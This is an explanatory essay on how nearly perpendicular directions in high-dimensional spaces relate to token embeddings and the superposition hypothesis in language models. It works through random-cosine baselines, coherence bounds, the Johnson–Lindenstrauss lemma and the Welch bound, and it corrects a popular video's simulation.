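# Quasi-orthogonality of token embeddings and what it implies for storing features in superposition

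## Token embeddings, near-perpendicular directions and superposition

Two vectors are quasi-orthogonal when the angle between them is close to a right angle. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d exactly perpendicular directions, but when d is in the hundreds or thousands, it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Researchers who study how language models work internally use this fact to explain how a model that represents text as lists of a few thousand numbers could represent many more than a few thousand properties of that text. Token embeddings, the table of learned vectors with which a model's computation begins, are the easiest vectors to check because anyone with the model's weights can read them directly and compare every pair.

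### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment that includes a space (Svozil, *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, 2026). Each token has an integer identifier that serves only as an address, so token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. The vocabulary is the full list of tokens, and V is its size. Variants of BERT, an early Google language model, have roughly 30,000 to 50,000 tokens (Luisto, *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, 2025). Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, has about 128,000, and some models have more.

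The embedding matrix has one row of d numbers for each token, and that row is the token's embedding. The dimension d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model from OpenAI, 12,288 in GPT-3 and 16,384 in the largest Llama 3 model. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, or 65 embeddings per dimension, and the largest Llama 3 has about eight embeddings per dimension. Because each of these two models has more embeddings than dimensions, its embeddings can't all be exactly perpendicular to one another.

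A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "bank" has the same one in "river bank" and "central bank". Their vectors diverge later, as the hidden state is updated. The hidden state starts as the token's embedding (plus a position vector in some designs), and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this running sum, called the residual stream, as the central pathway through the model. The residual stream has d dimensions at every layer, so everything a middle layer represents about a passage has to share those d dimensions.

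The model computes a score for each possible next token by taking the inner product of the final hidden state with that token's vector in the unembedding, a second set of V vectors. Some models, including GPT-2, have tied embeddings, meaning they use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding, so any change training makes to the output vectors also changes the input vectors. The larger Llama models keep two separate matrices, so a measurement on one may not hold for the other.

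### Cosines and quasi-orthogonality

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A set of vectors is quasi-orthogonal at a tolerance ε when the cosine of every pair lies between −ε and ε. A tolerance of 0.1 allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, and 0.01 allows angles within about 0.6 degrees of 90. The coherence of a set is the largest absolute cosine between any two different vectors in it, so a set is quasi-orthogonal at ε exactly when its coherence is at most ε.

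Three dimensions are enough to show the idea, though the effect is much stronger in higher dimensions. The four long diagonals of a cube have directions (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Each has length √3, and the inner product of any two is either 1 or −1, so every cosine is 1/3 or −1/3. Only three directions can be mutually perpendicular in this space, but it fits these four if each pair deviates from a right angle by 19.5 degrees. No other choice of four directions has a smaller maximum deviation. Kainen and Kůrková report in *Quasiorthogonal Dimension* that if more than d directions are placed in d dimensions, at least one pair must deviate from a right angle by arcsin(1/d) or more. This minimum is 30 degrees in the plane but less than a tenth of a degree in 768 dimensions, where one extra direction can therefore be added with almost no loss of perpendicularity.

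### Features as directions, and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". The usual hypothesis about how models do this is that each feature has its own direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when the hidden state is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

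h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

Here m is the number of features, x₁ is the value of the first one (zero when it is absent) and w₁ is its representation vector. To read a value back, one takes the inner product of h with a probe vector, which may be the representation vector or another direction that works better. A feature can be a complicated function of the text; only the step from feature values to hidden state has to be linear. Svozil cautions that a successful reading shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it in its computation.

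If all the feature directions were perpendicular, each feature could be read without disturbance from the others, but the number of features m could not exceed the dimension d. In superposition m exceeds d, so some directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, which is the part of a feature's reading that comes from other active features. Suppose "French" has direction u and "legal document" has direction v, both of length one, and the cosine between them is 0.1. For a hidden state h = au + bv, the reading along u is a + 0.1b. An English contract, with a = 0 and b = 1, therefore gets a reading of 0.1 for "French". One such error is harmless, but with fifty other features active the errors may add up to something as large as the value being read.

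Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network could tolerate this because features are sparse. Most features are absent from most texts, so the number active at once, k, is far smaller than m, and a nonlinear step such as a threshold can remove the small false readings that remain. They trained small networks on artificial data and found superposition when the features were sparse. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. It is widely used, but Beckmann and Queloz note that it may turn out to be false. It is hard to test partly because nobody has a list of a large model's features. Researchers estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

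### The idea before language models

The geometry was studied long before language models existed. Kainen and Kůrková find it implicit in work on packing caps onto spheres by Rankin in 1955 and Wyner in 1967, and they credit Robert Hecht-Nielsen, a neural-network researcher, with introducing the notion of a quasi-orthogonal set before 1991. In 1992 Hecht-Nielsen and Kůrková conjectured that at any fixed tolerance the size of the largest such set, which Kainen and Kůrková call the quasi-orthogonal dimension, grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Kainen and Kůrková proved this the next year. In a commentary on the proof for Reliable Computing, Vladik Kreinovich gave an early version of the sparsity argument, that squeezing many measurements into few dimensions roughly preserves the distances between objects if each object is abnormal in only a few respects. Words were an early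 application. *HNC's MatchPlus System* (Gallant, Caid and colleagues) describes a document search system, built by Hecht-Nielsen's company HNC, that represented words, documents and queries as vectors of about 300 dimensions. According to *TIPSTER Phase I Final Report* (Caid, Gallant and colleagues), after training, words with similar uses such as "NASA" and "Space Shuttle" point in about the same direction, while "NASA" and "peanut" are approximately orthogonal. A separate tradition chose its vectors at random and computed with them directly. In *Hyperdimensional Computing*, Kanerva (2009) assigned a random vector of 10,000 bits to each basic item, relied on any two being nearly orthogonal, and represented a set of items by the sum of their vectors. The items can be recovered from the sum by finding the best match, subtracting it and repeating, but Kanerva warned that this works only for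 small sets, which is the same limit on k that superposition faces.

### The argument in four links

Short accounts of superposition often go straight from the abundance of nearly perpendicular directions to the conclusion that models use them. When token embeddings serve as the evidence, the reasoning has four links:

1. Independently chosen random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.
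2. A model's token embeddings resemble such random vectors.
3. The model's internal features resemble its token embeddings.
4. Therefore many more than d features fit in d dimensions.

Each of these claims can fail while the others hold. The claim about random vectors is a theorem, but its usefulness depends on how large a cosine we tolerate. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions typically has a size of about 1/√d, or 0.036 when d is 768. Almost every random pair in that space falls within a tolerance of 0.1, but nearly four in five exceed a tolerance of 0.01.

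Token embeddings may not resemble independent random vectors, because training tends to give similar vectors to tokens with similar uses. Luisto compared pairs of input embeddings in each of thirteen models and found that most cosines were positive in almost every model. The average cosine for the smallest GPT-2 was 0.27, whereas random vectors would average zero.

The geometry gives the least support to the step from token embeddings to features. An embedding is a row in a table that the model looks up before it processes any context. Researchers infer a feature direction in the twentieth layer from hidden states, and the tokenizer's vocabulary size V has no bearing on how many such directions there are. Luisto suggests that if a model does have almost orthogonal directions for meanings, most token embeddings would be mixtures of them. Two mixtures that share some of these directions overlap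 even when the directions themselves barely do, so crowded embeddings are compatible with well-separated features. Well-separated embeddings also would not guarantee well-separated features in later layers.

Svozil points out that the geometry allows exponentially many near-perpendicular directions, but this does not show that a trained model uses them all. Svozil also notes that a large dictionary may be unreadable when many of its entries are active together. "Fit" therefore has to mean that the features can be read back with acceptable error, which depends on k, on the strengths of the active features and on the method of reading.

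If a link in the argument fails, token embeddings no longer lend superposition the support they were supposed to. Superposition could still occur, because a model could store many features even if its token embeddings did not look at all random. Training might even do better than chance by keeping the widest separation for features that the model often needs to read together, a possibility Svozil also raises.

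### Three strengths of "nearly perpendicular"

Calling a set of vectors "nearly perpendicular" can mean at least three things, and a set of embeddings can satisfy one and fail another. It can mean that every pair has a small cosine, which is quasi-orthogonality as defined above. It can mean that typical pairs have a small cosine, with some exceptions. Or it can mean that the average squared cosine over all pairs is small.

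Requiring every pair to be nearly perpendicular is the hardest condition to meet, because a single pair can violate it. In an invented vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, suppose the embeddings are random vectors in 768 dimensions, except that each token has one near-twin, such as the same word with and without a leading space. If twins have a cosine of 0.8, the coherence is 0.8 and the set is far from quasi-orthogonal at 0.1. But only 25,000 of the 1.25 billion pairs are twins. The typical pair is as close to perpendicular as it would be without them, and the average squared cosine is about one per cent higher.

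If, instead of twins, the vocabulary contains a clump of 5,000 tokens, perhaps rare ones, that all have cosines of 0.9 with one another, then pairs inside the clump are 1 per cent of the total. A typical pair still has a small cosine, but the average squared cosine is about seven times what random vectors would give, because squaring gives large cosines more weight. This could easily be missed in a histogram of cosines, where the clump would appear as a small bump far out on the right. Conversely, if the average squared cosine is small, most pairs must have small cosines.

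Which version of near-orthogonality matters depends on the guarantee one wants for stored features. A bound on every pair limits the worst case. If k features are active, each with strength one, the interference in any reading is at most (k − 1)ε, whichever features they are. With ε at 0.1 and eleven features active, that bound equals the signal, so it is safe but not very useful. The average squared cosine gives a much smaller figure for the typical error, about 0.11 for eleven features along random directions in 768 dimensions, provided the unwanted contributions vary in sign and do not line up. However, this average gives every pair equal weight, although some pairs are active together more often than others in real text. "French" and "legal document" may seldom be active together, so a large overlap between them would do little harm, but the same overlap between "French" and "Paris" would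 often disturb readings.

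## Computing what random vectors would give

A cosine of 0.1 between two embeddings is unremarkable in 768 dimensions, but a random pair in 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach it. A measured cosine should therefore be compared with a random baseline, which is the distribution of cosines among the same number of independent vectors in the same dimension, with every direction equally likely. Most of this baseline can be found with a short calculation instead of a simulation.

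### The cosine of one random pair

The cosine between two independent random unit vectors u and v is their inner product. Rotating the space changes neither the angle between them nor the distribution of random directions, so we can rotate until u is (1, 0, …, 0). The inner product is then v₁, the first coordinate of v, so we only need to consider one coordinate of a single random vector.

Vershynin's graduate textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* uses symmetry to derive the mean and variance of v₁. The vectors v and −v are equally likely, so v₁ has mean zero. Because v has length one, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. The coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Since the mean is zero, the variance is also 1/d, and the standard deviation is 1/√d.

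The full distribution takes one more step. The points of the sphere with v₁ = t form a smaller sphere of radius √(1−t²), which has d − 2 dimensions, so its area is proportional to (1−t²)^((d−2)/2). The surface slants at that height, which makes a thin band around it wider than its vertical thickness by a factor of 1/√(1−t²). Multiplying the two gives the density of the cosine:

density at t ∝ (1−t²)^((d−3)/2), for t between −1 and 1

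The constant in front is Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine is equally likely and random vectors have no tendency to be perpendicular. In 768 dimensions the exponent is 382.5, and the density at a cosine of 0.1 is 2 per cent of its value at zero.

As d grows, the curve approaches a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. Plots in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) show that it is already very close to normal in five dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang also proved that the histogram of angles between all pairs in a set of random vectors approaches a normal curve as the set and the dimension grow, however fast one grows relative to the other. A single set of random vectors as large as the vocabulary is therefore enough to show the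 shape.

### Why the mass lies near every equator

If u is the north pole of a sphere of radius one, the vectors perpendicular to u form the equator, and a vector's cosine with u is its height above or below the equator. On an ordinary globe, the circle of latitude at height 0.1 is only half a per cent shorter than the equator. On the sphere in 768 dimensions, the slice at height 0.1 is half a per cent smaller in each of 766 directions, so its area is about 0.995^766, or 0.02, times the equator's. Slices away from the equator have almost no area compared with it, so a random vector almost always lands near the equator.

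The pole was arbitrary, so nearly all points are close to any given equator. The few exceptions are different points for different equators. This is consistent with every point being the pole of some equator, and therefore as far from that equator as possible.

*An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) gives a version for solid balls. A ball of volume 1 has a radius of about √(d/17), or 6.7 in 768 dimensions. Yet about 96 per cent of its volume lies in a slab 1 unit thick, centred on any flat slice through the middle, and this share is roughly the same in every high dimension. Ball points out that most of the volume is still near the surface, even though all these slabs meet at the centre.

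Ball also has a short proof of a bound on large cosines. The points whose cosine with u is at least t form a cap around the pole. The cap's share of the sphere's surface equals the share of the solid ball taken up by the cone that joins the cap to the centre. If t is no more than about 0.7, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1−t²), so its share of the volume is at most (1−t²)^(d/2), which is at most exp(−dt²/2). An equal cap around the south pole accounts for the negative cosines, so

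P(|cosine| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/2)

The bound is convenient but loose. For d = 768 and t = 0.1, it gives 4.3 per cent, while the exact density gives 0.55 per cent, or about one pair in 180.

### The typical size is not the mean

The expected cosine of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is 0, and its root mean square (the square root of the average squared cosine) is 1/√d. Luisto, citing Vershynin, mistakenly gives 1/√d as the expected cosine. Vershynin computes the average squared cosine, 1/d, and concludes that the inner product is of order 1/√d with high probability. Vaswani's lecture slides *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML* summarise this part of Vershynin's book correctly. The average absolute cosine is about 0.8/√d. In 768 dimensions, the mean is 0, the average absolute value is 0.029 and the root mean square is 0.036.

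Taking 1/√d for the expected cosine between random vectors could lead someone testing a model to mistake its embeddings for random ones. Suppose the embeddings of 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions had an average cosine of 0.036, which is about 1/√768. For random vectors, the average over all 1.25 billion pairs has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of only about one millionth, so an average of 0.036 would be overwhelming evidence that the embeddings are not independent and evenly spread.

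The figure of one millionth holds because the cosines of any two different pairs are independent, even when the pairs share a vector, so the variance of the average is 1/d divided by the number of pairs. The average squared cosine is almost as stable. For these 50,000 vectors, the effective dimension (one divided by the average squared cosine) would be within about 0.1 of 768 in nearly every draw.

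### The largest cosine among many vectors

A set of n vectors has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and with so many chances some pair will have an unusually large cosine. The union bound limits how large. It is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, and each exceeds t in size with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/2), so

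P(some pair has |cosine| ≥ t) ≤ n²·exp(−dt²/2)

The right-hand side equals 1 when t = √(4 ln n / d), where ln is the natural logarithm, and it falls quickly for larger t. The largest cosine is therefore at most about √(4 ln n / d). This limit is only approximate because a probability bound of 1 guarantees nothing. Replacing 4 ln n with 4 ln n + 2 ln(1/δ) gives a limit that the largest cosine exceeds with probability below δ. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the approximate limit is 0.101, and the limit with a 1 per cent chance of failure is 0.111.

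Luisto found the expected maximum hard to derive and simulated it instead, but statisticians had already derived its limiting distribution. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) covers the largest absolute cosine, called the coherence. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) cover the smallest and largest angles separately. When ln n is small compared with d, the coherence divided by 2√(ln n / d) tends to 1. Since 2√(ln n / d) equals √(4 ln n / d), the union bound gives the correct leading term.

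Cai and Jiang also found the next term. For large n and d, the squared coherence times d is close to 4 ln n − ln ln n plus a random remainder whose distribution settles down to a fixed shape if (ln n)² is small compared with d. A slightly different form of their result covers larger n as well, and it gives a formula for the median coherence:

median ≈ √(1 − exp(−(4 ln n − ln ln n − 2.49)/d))

Their proof uses the independence of any two cosines. Three or more cosines are not independent as a group, because if u is very close to both v and w, then v and w must be close to each other. But pairwise independence is enough to show that the number of vector pairs beyond a high threshold t approximately follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare, independent events do. The chance that no pair exceeds t is then close to exp(−N·p), where N is the number of pairs and p is the exact probability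 that a single pair exceeds t. Solving N·p = ln 2 for t, with p computed from the exact density, gives the median coherence without the limit formula.

Summing over pairs makes the union bound only slightly too high, because large cosines are rare and seldom occur together. Nearly all of the overestimate comes from the bound on the probability for a single pair, which is about 17 times too high at the relevant threshold for 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The resulting error in the threshold is still small, because this far out in the tail a slight change in the threshold changes the probability by a factor of 17.

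### Baselines for three embedding matrices

The columns below use roughly the embedding matrix shapes of the smallest GPT-2, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the largest Llama 3. The figures come from the formulas above and describe random vectors, not the models' trained embeddings.

| | d = 768, n = 50,000 | d = 4,096, n = 32,000 | d = 16,384, n = 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1.25 billion | 512 million | 8.2 billion |
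| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.036 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 0.029 | 0.0125 | 0.0062 |
| Expected number of pairs beyond 0.1 | 6.9 million | 0.07 | effectively 0 |
| Median of the largest \|cosine\| | 0.221 | 0.094 | 0.051 |
| √(4 ln n / d) | 0.237 | 0.101 | 0.054 |

In 768 dimensions, a standard deviation of 0.036 means that angles typically differ from perpendicular by about two degrees. Only 0.55 per cent of pairs exceed 0.1, but that is still nearly seven million pairs. A random vocabulary of this size is therefore not quasi-orthogonal at a tolerance of 0.1, so failing that test is not by itself a defect in a trained one. However, the average cosine of 0.27 that Luisto measured for the smallest GPT-2 is higher than the cosine of even the closest pair in a typical random vocabulary of the same size.

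In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. The largest cosine among the 512 million pairs has a median of about 0.094 and falls between 0.091 and 0.101 in nine draws out of ten. About 93 per cent of random vocabularies would have no pair beyond 0.1, so even one trained pair at 0.15 would be a departure from the baseline.

The vocabulary size has little effect on these maxima because they depend on it only through its logarithm. Doubling the vocabulary from 32,000 to 64,000 would raise the median maximum from 0.094 to 0.098, whereas halving the dimension to 2,048 would raise it to 0.133.

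It is easy to confuse the typical pair with the worst one. For example, *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical and experimental study of training language models with very low-precision numbers, correctly gives the cosine of random unit vectors a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d. It then assumes that every pair of token embeddings has a cosine of order 1/√d, and uses this to prove that the spread of embeddings over directions follows the frequencies of the tokens. For random vectors, the worst pair's cosine is larger than 1/√d by a factor of roughly √(4 ln n). If the vocabulary stays fixed while the dimension grows, this factor is a constant that "of order" can absorb, but it isn't small. With 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the worst pair's cosine is about six times the typical size.

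### Simulating the baseline for any model

Simulation is still useful as a check on the formulas, and for statistics that have no simple formula. The steps are short:

1. Read the number of rows V and the dimension d from the shape of the model's embedding matrix.
2. Fill a matrix of the same shape with independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and divide each row by its length.
3. Compute the cosines a few thousand rows at a time by multiplying each block with the transpose of the whole matrix. Leave out each row's cosine with itself, and count each pair once.
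4. Keep running totals of the mean, the mean square, the number of pairs beyond each tolerance and the largest absolute value.
5. Repeat with new random draws to see how much the maximum varies. The mean and the mean square will barely change.
6. Run the same code on the trained matrix.

Working in blocks saves memory, since the full table of cosines for 50,000 tokens would take about 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The normal distribution is the right choice because its density depends only on a vector's length, so every direction is equally likely. Drawing each coordinate uniformly from 0 to 1 would be a serious error because no vector would have negative coordinates, and typical cosines would be near 0.75.

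A random sample of pairs is enough to estimate the mean and the histogram of the cosines, but it usually underestimates the maximum. Among one million pairs of random vectors in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.18, compared with 0.22 among all pairs of 50,000 random vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The maximum from a sample of trained embedding pairs therefore needs to be compared with the maximum from the same number of random pairs.

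Ready-made correlation functions subtract the average of each vector's own coordinates before computing the cosine. Cai and Jiang show that this only reduces the effective number of dimensions by one for random vectors, but it could have a larger effect on trained embeddings. This step also differs from centring, which subtracts the average vector of the whole set.

Cai and colleagues suggest testing whether data are evenly spread over directions by checking whether the smallest angle is too small. Their simulations, which covered only two to five dimensions, suggest that this shouldn't be the only test. In five dimensions, at a 5 per cent significance level, it detected unevenness in 99 per cent of runs on normal data whose coordinates had a correlation of 0.9, but in only 18 per cent when the correlation was 0.5. The smallest angle depends on a single pair, which moderate unevenness across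 the whole set may not affect much. The mean and mean square of the cosines use every pair and would usually reveal such unevenness sooner.

### What independence and uniform direction each contribute

The baseline assumes that the vectors are independent and that each is equally likely to point in any direction. For a single pair, only one of the vectors has to be uniform. If u is any fixed vector and v is uniformly random, the cosine has exactly the density above. Freshly drawn random vectors will therefore be nearly perpendicular to a model's embeddings even if the embeddings are tightly bunched, so testing the embeddings requires comparing them with one another.

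Independent vectors can still have large cosines with one another, as they do when all are drawn from a narrow cone. Vershynin gives the average squared inner product of two independent draws from the same distribution as the sum of the squared entries of the matrix E[vvᵀ], the average of v times its own transpose. For vectors of length one, the eigenvalues of this matrix are the average shares of squared length along d perpendicular directions. They add up to 1, and the average squared cosine is the sum of their squares, which is smallest, at 1/d, when all the shares are equal. If the vectors were spread evenly over only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the average squared cosine would be 1/100 and a typical cosine would be 0.1.

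Equal shares determine the average squared cosine but not the largest cosine. Suppose each of 32,000 vectors is one of the 4,096 coordinate axes, picked at random. The shares are equal and the expected squared cosine is 1/4,096, as in the baseline. But each axis is picked about eight times, so many pairs are identical and the coherence is 1. To keep the largest cosine small, the distribution must also not be concentrated in particular directions.

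The directions don't have to be uniformly distributed. Lecture slides from UMass and course notes from the University of Washington use vectors whose coordinates are independently +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so the vectors point only to the corners of a cube. Because the coordinates are independent, the inner product of two such vectors is a sum of d independent terms, each +1/d or −1/d. It has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the same tail bound of 2·exp(−dt²/2). The union bound then works as before.

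If vectors are uniform in direction but not independent, their cosines can take any value. For example, if v is a copy of a uniformly random vector u, then v is also uniformly random, but their cosine is 1. If d perpendicular axes are randomly rotated together, each axis points in a uniformly random direction, but every cosine between them is zero. Training makes embeddings depend on one another, which could make their cosines larger or smaller than the baseline.

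## Finding how many nearly perpendicular directions fit

The random baseline gives the overlap to expect from a given number of vectors. To judge whether a model has room for its features, we instead fix the dimension d and the tolerance ε and find the number of directions m. The answer depends on whether we want the number that random choice supplies, the number in the best possible arrangement, or an upper limit. In 768 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.1, the standard random argument guarantees only six directions, fewer than the 768 given by the coordinate axes. Computer searches have found arrangements of 8,000. The upper limit worked out below is about 2 × 10³⁸.

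### What random choice guarantees

By the union bound, some draw of m random vectors has no cosine beyond ε whenever m²·exp(−dε²/2) is below 1. Solving for m gives the usual guarantee:

m < exp(dε²/4)

The blog post *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* (Longest path search) proves this only for positive cosines. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves the two-sided version and shows that (2/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) dimensions are enough for m directions at tolerance ε, with probability δ of failure. At a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, about 6,450 dimensions are enough for a million directions, and about 9,200 for a billion. Halving the tolerance quadruples both figures.

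The guaranteed number of directions grows exponentially with d, but it starts very low. At a tolerance of 0.1, it is 6 in 768 dimensions, 28,000 in 4,096 and about 2 × 10¹³ in 12,288. It exceeds d, the number of coordinate axes, only above about 3,200 dimensions. At a tolerance of 0.01, that threshold rises to about 530,000 dimensions, far more than any model discussed so far has.

Choosing the vectors one at a time guarantees more of them than drawing them all at once. Each vector already in the set rules out two caps of the sphere, one around it and one around its opposite, which together cover at most 2·exp(−dε²/2) of the surface. There is room for another vector until the caps cover the whole sphere, so at least ½·exp(dε²/2) vectors fit. In 4,096 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.1, this raises the guarantee from 28,000 to 390 million. In 768 dimensions, even the exact area of the caps guarantees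 only about 180 vectors, which is still fewer than the 768 axes.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Accounts of superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma instead of this direct argument. The lemma is about compressing data. Take any m points in a space of any dimension, and choose a distortion δ between 0 and 1. If d is greater than 8 ln m / δ², some linear map into d dimensions changes every squared distance between two of the points by a factor of no less than 1 − δ and no more than 1 + δ. The original dimension does not appear in the condition. As Luisto illustrates, 10,000 images of a million pixels each can be squeezed into about 7,000 dimensions at a distortion of 0.1, and ten million images need only about 13,000. (Published proofs use different constants in place of 8, some as large as 200.)

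Getting from distances to cosines takes one more step. Start with m perpendicular unit vectors in m dimensions and add the origin to the set of points, so that the map also preserves lengths. For any two vectors a and b,

⟨a, b⟩ = (|a|² + |b|² − |a − b|²) / 2

Before the map, each vector has squared length 1 and the squared distance between them is 2. After it, each squared length is at most 1 + δ and the squared distance is at least 2(1 − δ), so the inner product is at most 2δ. The opposite bounds on length and distance show that it is at least −2δ. Guha (2026) derives the same limits in *Representational Capacity*. The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths, which is at least 1 − δ, so its absolute value is at most 2δ/(1 − δ).

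This route gives very little at the sizes of real models. For a tolerance of 1/3 in 768 dimensions, Luisto sets δ to 1/6 and finds that the lemma guarantees only 13 directions. Even that is slightly too generous, because keeping 2δ/(1 − δ) within 1/3 requires a δ of 1/7, which lowers the guarantee to six. At a tolerance of 0.1, the lemma guarantees more directions than dimensions only above roughly 37,000 dimensions. (Luisto's figure is 29,748.)

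The lemma gives a weak bound here because it has to work for every possible set of points, whereas we only want one good set of directions. Converting distances into cosines also uses up about half of the tolerance. Since δ is roughly ε/2, the lemma guarantees about exp(dε²/32) directions, with an exponent one eighth of that in the direct random argument. *Longest path search* rightly objects to treating a result about how many dimensions a given set of points needs as if it were the same as a result about whether a set of nearly perpendicular vectors exists.

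### The Welch bound

The arguments so far show that at least a certain number of directions fit. The Welch bound, which bears the name of the information theorist Lloyd Welch, works from the other side. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, with m greater than d,

coherence ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

*Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank* (Alon, 2009) gives a short proof of an equivalent inequality. The inner products of the m vectors form an m-by-m table with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table add up to m, the sum of the diagonal, and at most d of them are nonzero because the vectors span at most d dimensions. If d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d, with equality when all the numbers are the same. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared entries, which is at most m + m(m − 1)ε² if no cosine exceeds ε. So m + m(m −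 1)ε² is at least m²/d, and solving for ε gives the bound.

The proof sets a lower bound on the average squared cosine, and the largest cosine can't be smaller than the square root of that average. For 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the average squared cosine is at least 0.00118, compared with 0.00130 for random vectors, so no arrangement can reduce the average by more than about 10 per cent below the random value. A better arrangement mainly makes the cosines more equal in size, which reduces the largest ones.

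Solving the inequality for m instead gives a limit on the number of directions:

m ≤ d(1 − ε²) / (1 − dε²), provided that ε is below 1/√d

At a tolerance of 0.01, at most 831 directions fit in 768 dimensions, only 63 more than the 768 that can be exactly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 6,936. So at this tolerance, no arrangement can give a model of either size exponentially many directions. Once ε reaches 1/√d, the typical size of a random cosine, the Welch bound no longer limits m.

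### Arrangements that reach the Welch bound

A set of vectors reaches equality in the Welch bound only if all the cosines have the same absolute value, which makes the set equiangular, and the d nonzero eigenvalues are equal, which makes it a tight frame. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define a tight frame as a set of vectors whose squared inner products with any vector x add up to a fixed multiple of |x|², so that the set covers every direction equally. A set with both properties is called an equiangular tight frame.

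The four diagonals of a cube form an equiangular tight frame, with cosines of ±1/3 that match the Welch bound for four vectors in three dimensions. The six lines that join opposite corners of a regular icosahedron form another, with cosines of ±1/√5. However, at most d(d + 1)/2 lines in d dimensions can be equiangular, and for most combinations of m vectors and d dimensions no equiangular tight frame exists.

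The smallest possible coherence can be hard to find exactly, even with only a few more vectors than dimensions. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (Bukh and Cox, 2018) studies d + r vectors in d dimensions, with r fixed and d growing. It determines the smallest possible coherence when r is 1, 2, 3, 7 or 23, and the result depends on whether r(r + 1)/2 equiangular lines exist in r dimensions. For other values of r, it gives only asymptotic estimates.

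Algebraic constructions give some very large sets of nearly perpendicular directions if the angles need not be equal. In four dimensions, the four coordinate axes and the eight directions (1, ±1, ±1, ±1)/2 make 12 directions, which split into three sets of four perpendicular ones. Any two directions from different sets have a cosine of ±1/2, which is ±1/√d. Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes from the 1970s, extend this pattern to every dimension d that is a power of four, giving d²/2 + d directions with cosines of 0 or ±1/√d.

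Because 4,096 is a power of four, a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for about 8.4 million directions with no cosine larger than 1/64, or about 0.0156. That cosine is within 0.03 per cent of the Welch bound for that many vectors. Lowering the tolerance from 1/64 to 0.01 reduces the maximum number of directions from at least 8.4 million to at most 6,936. The drop is this large because the tolerance falls below 1/√d, which is 1/64 in this dimension.

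### Ten thousand vectors in a hundred dimensions

The Welch bound can settle claims that a simulation appears to support. In the 3Blue1Brown video *How might LLMs store facts*, Grant Sanderson starts with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and runs a program that nudges them towards being perpendicular. A plot then appears to show every pair at an angle between 89 and 91 degrees. Sanderson presents this to illustrate the exponential growth that follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

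In 100 dimensions, 10,000 vectors cannot all be within one degree of perpendicular to each other. By the Welch bound, the largest absolute cosine between any two of them is at least √(9,900 / (100 × 9,999)), or 0.0995, so at least one pair must be 5.7 degrees or more from perpendicular. A one-degree limit requires absolute cosines of at most 0.0175, and no more than 103 vectors can meet it in 100 dimensions.

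Sanderson and Sun (2024) correct the error in the written version of the lesson, explaining that the optimisation had pushed some pairs of vectors to inner products near 1 or −1 because the cost function hardly penalised them. Sanderson now thinks the arrangement is impossible, and the Welch bound proves it. (The correction mistakenly refers to 100,000 vectors at one point.) The text also widens the example of "nearly perpendicular" to between 85 and 95 degrees, but at most 412 vectors fit in 100 dimensions at that tolerance, so the demonstration would still fail.

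A page of notes titled *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* contains what appears to be the video's code. Its loss function adds up the amount by which the absolute value of each pair's cosine exceeds 0.01. One pair of identical vectors therefore adds as much loss as 99 pairs with cosines of 0.02. If the 10,000 vectors collapsed onto 100 perpendicular axes, with 100 identical vectors on each, about 495,000 pairs would coincide and add about 490,000 to the loss, while all other pairs would add nothing. The random starting arrangement has a loss of about 3.5 million, so making vectors identical can greatly reduce the loss.

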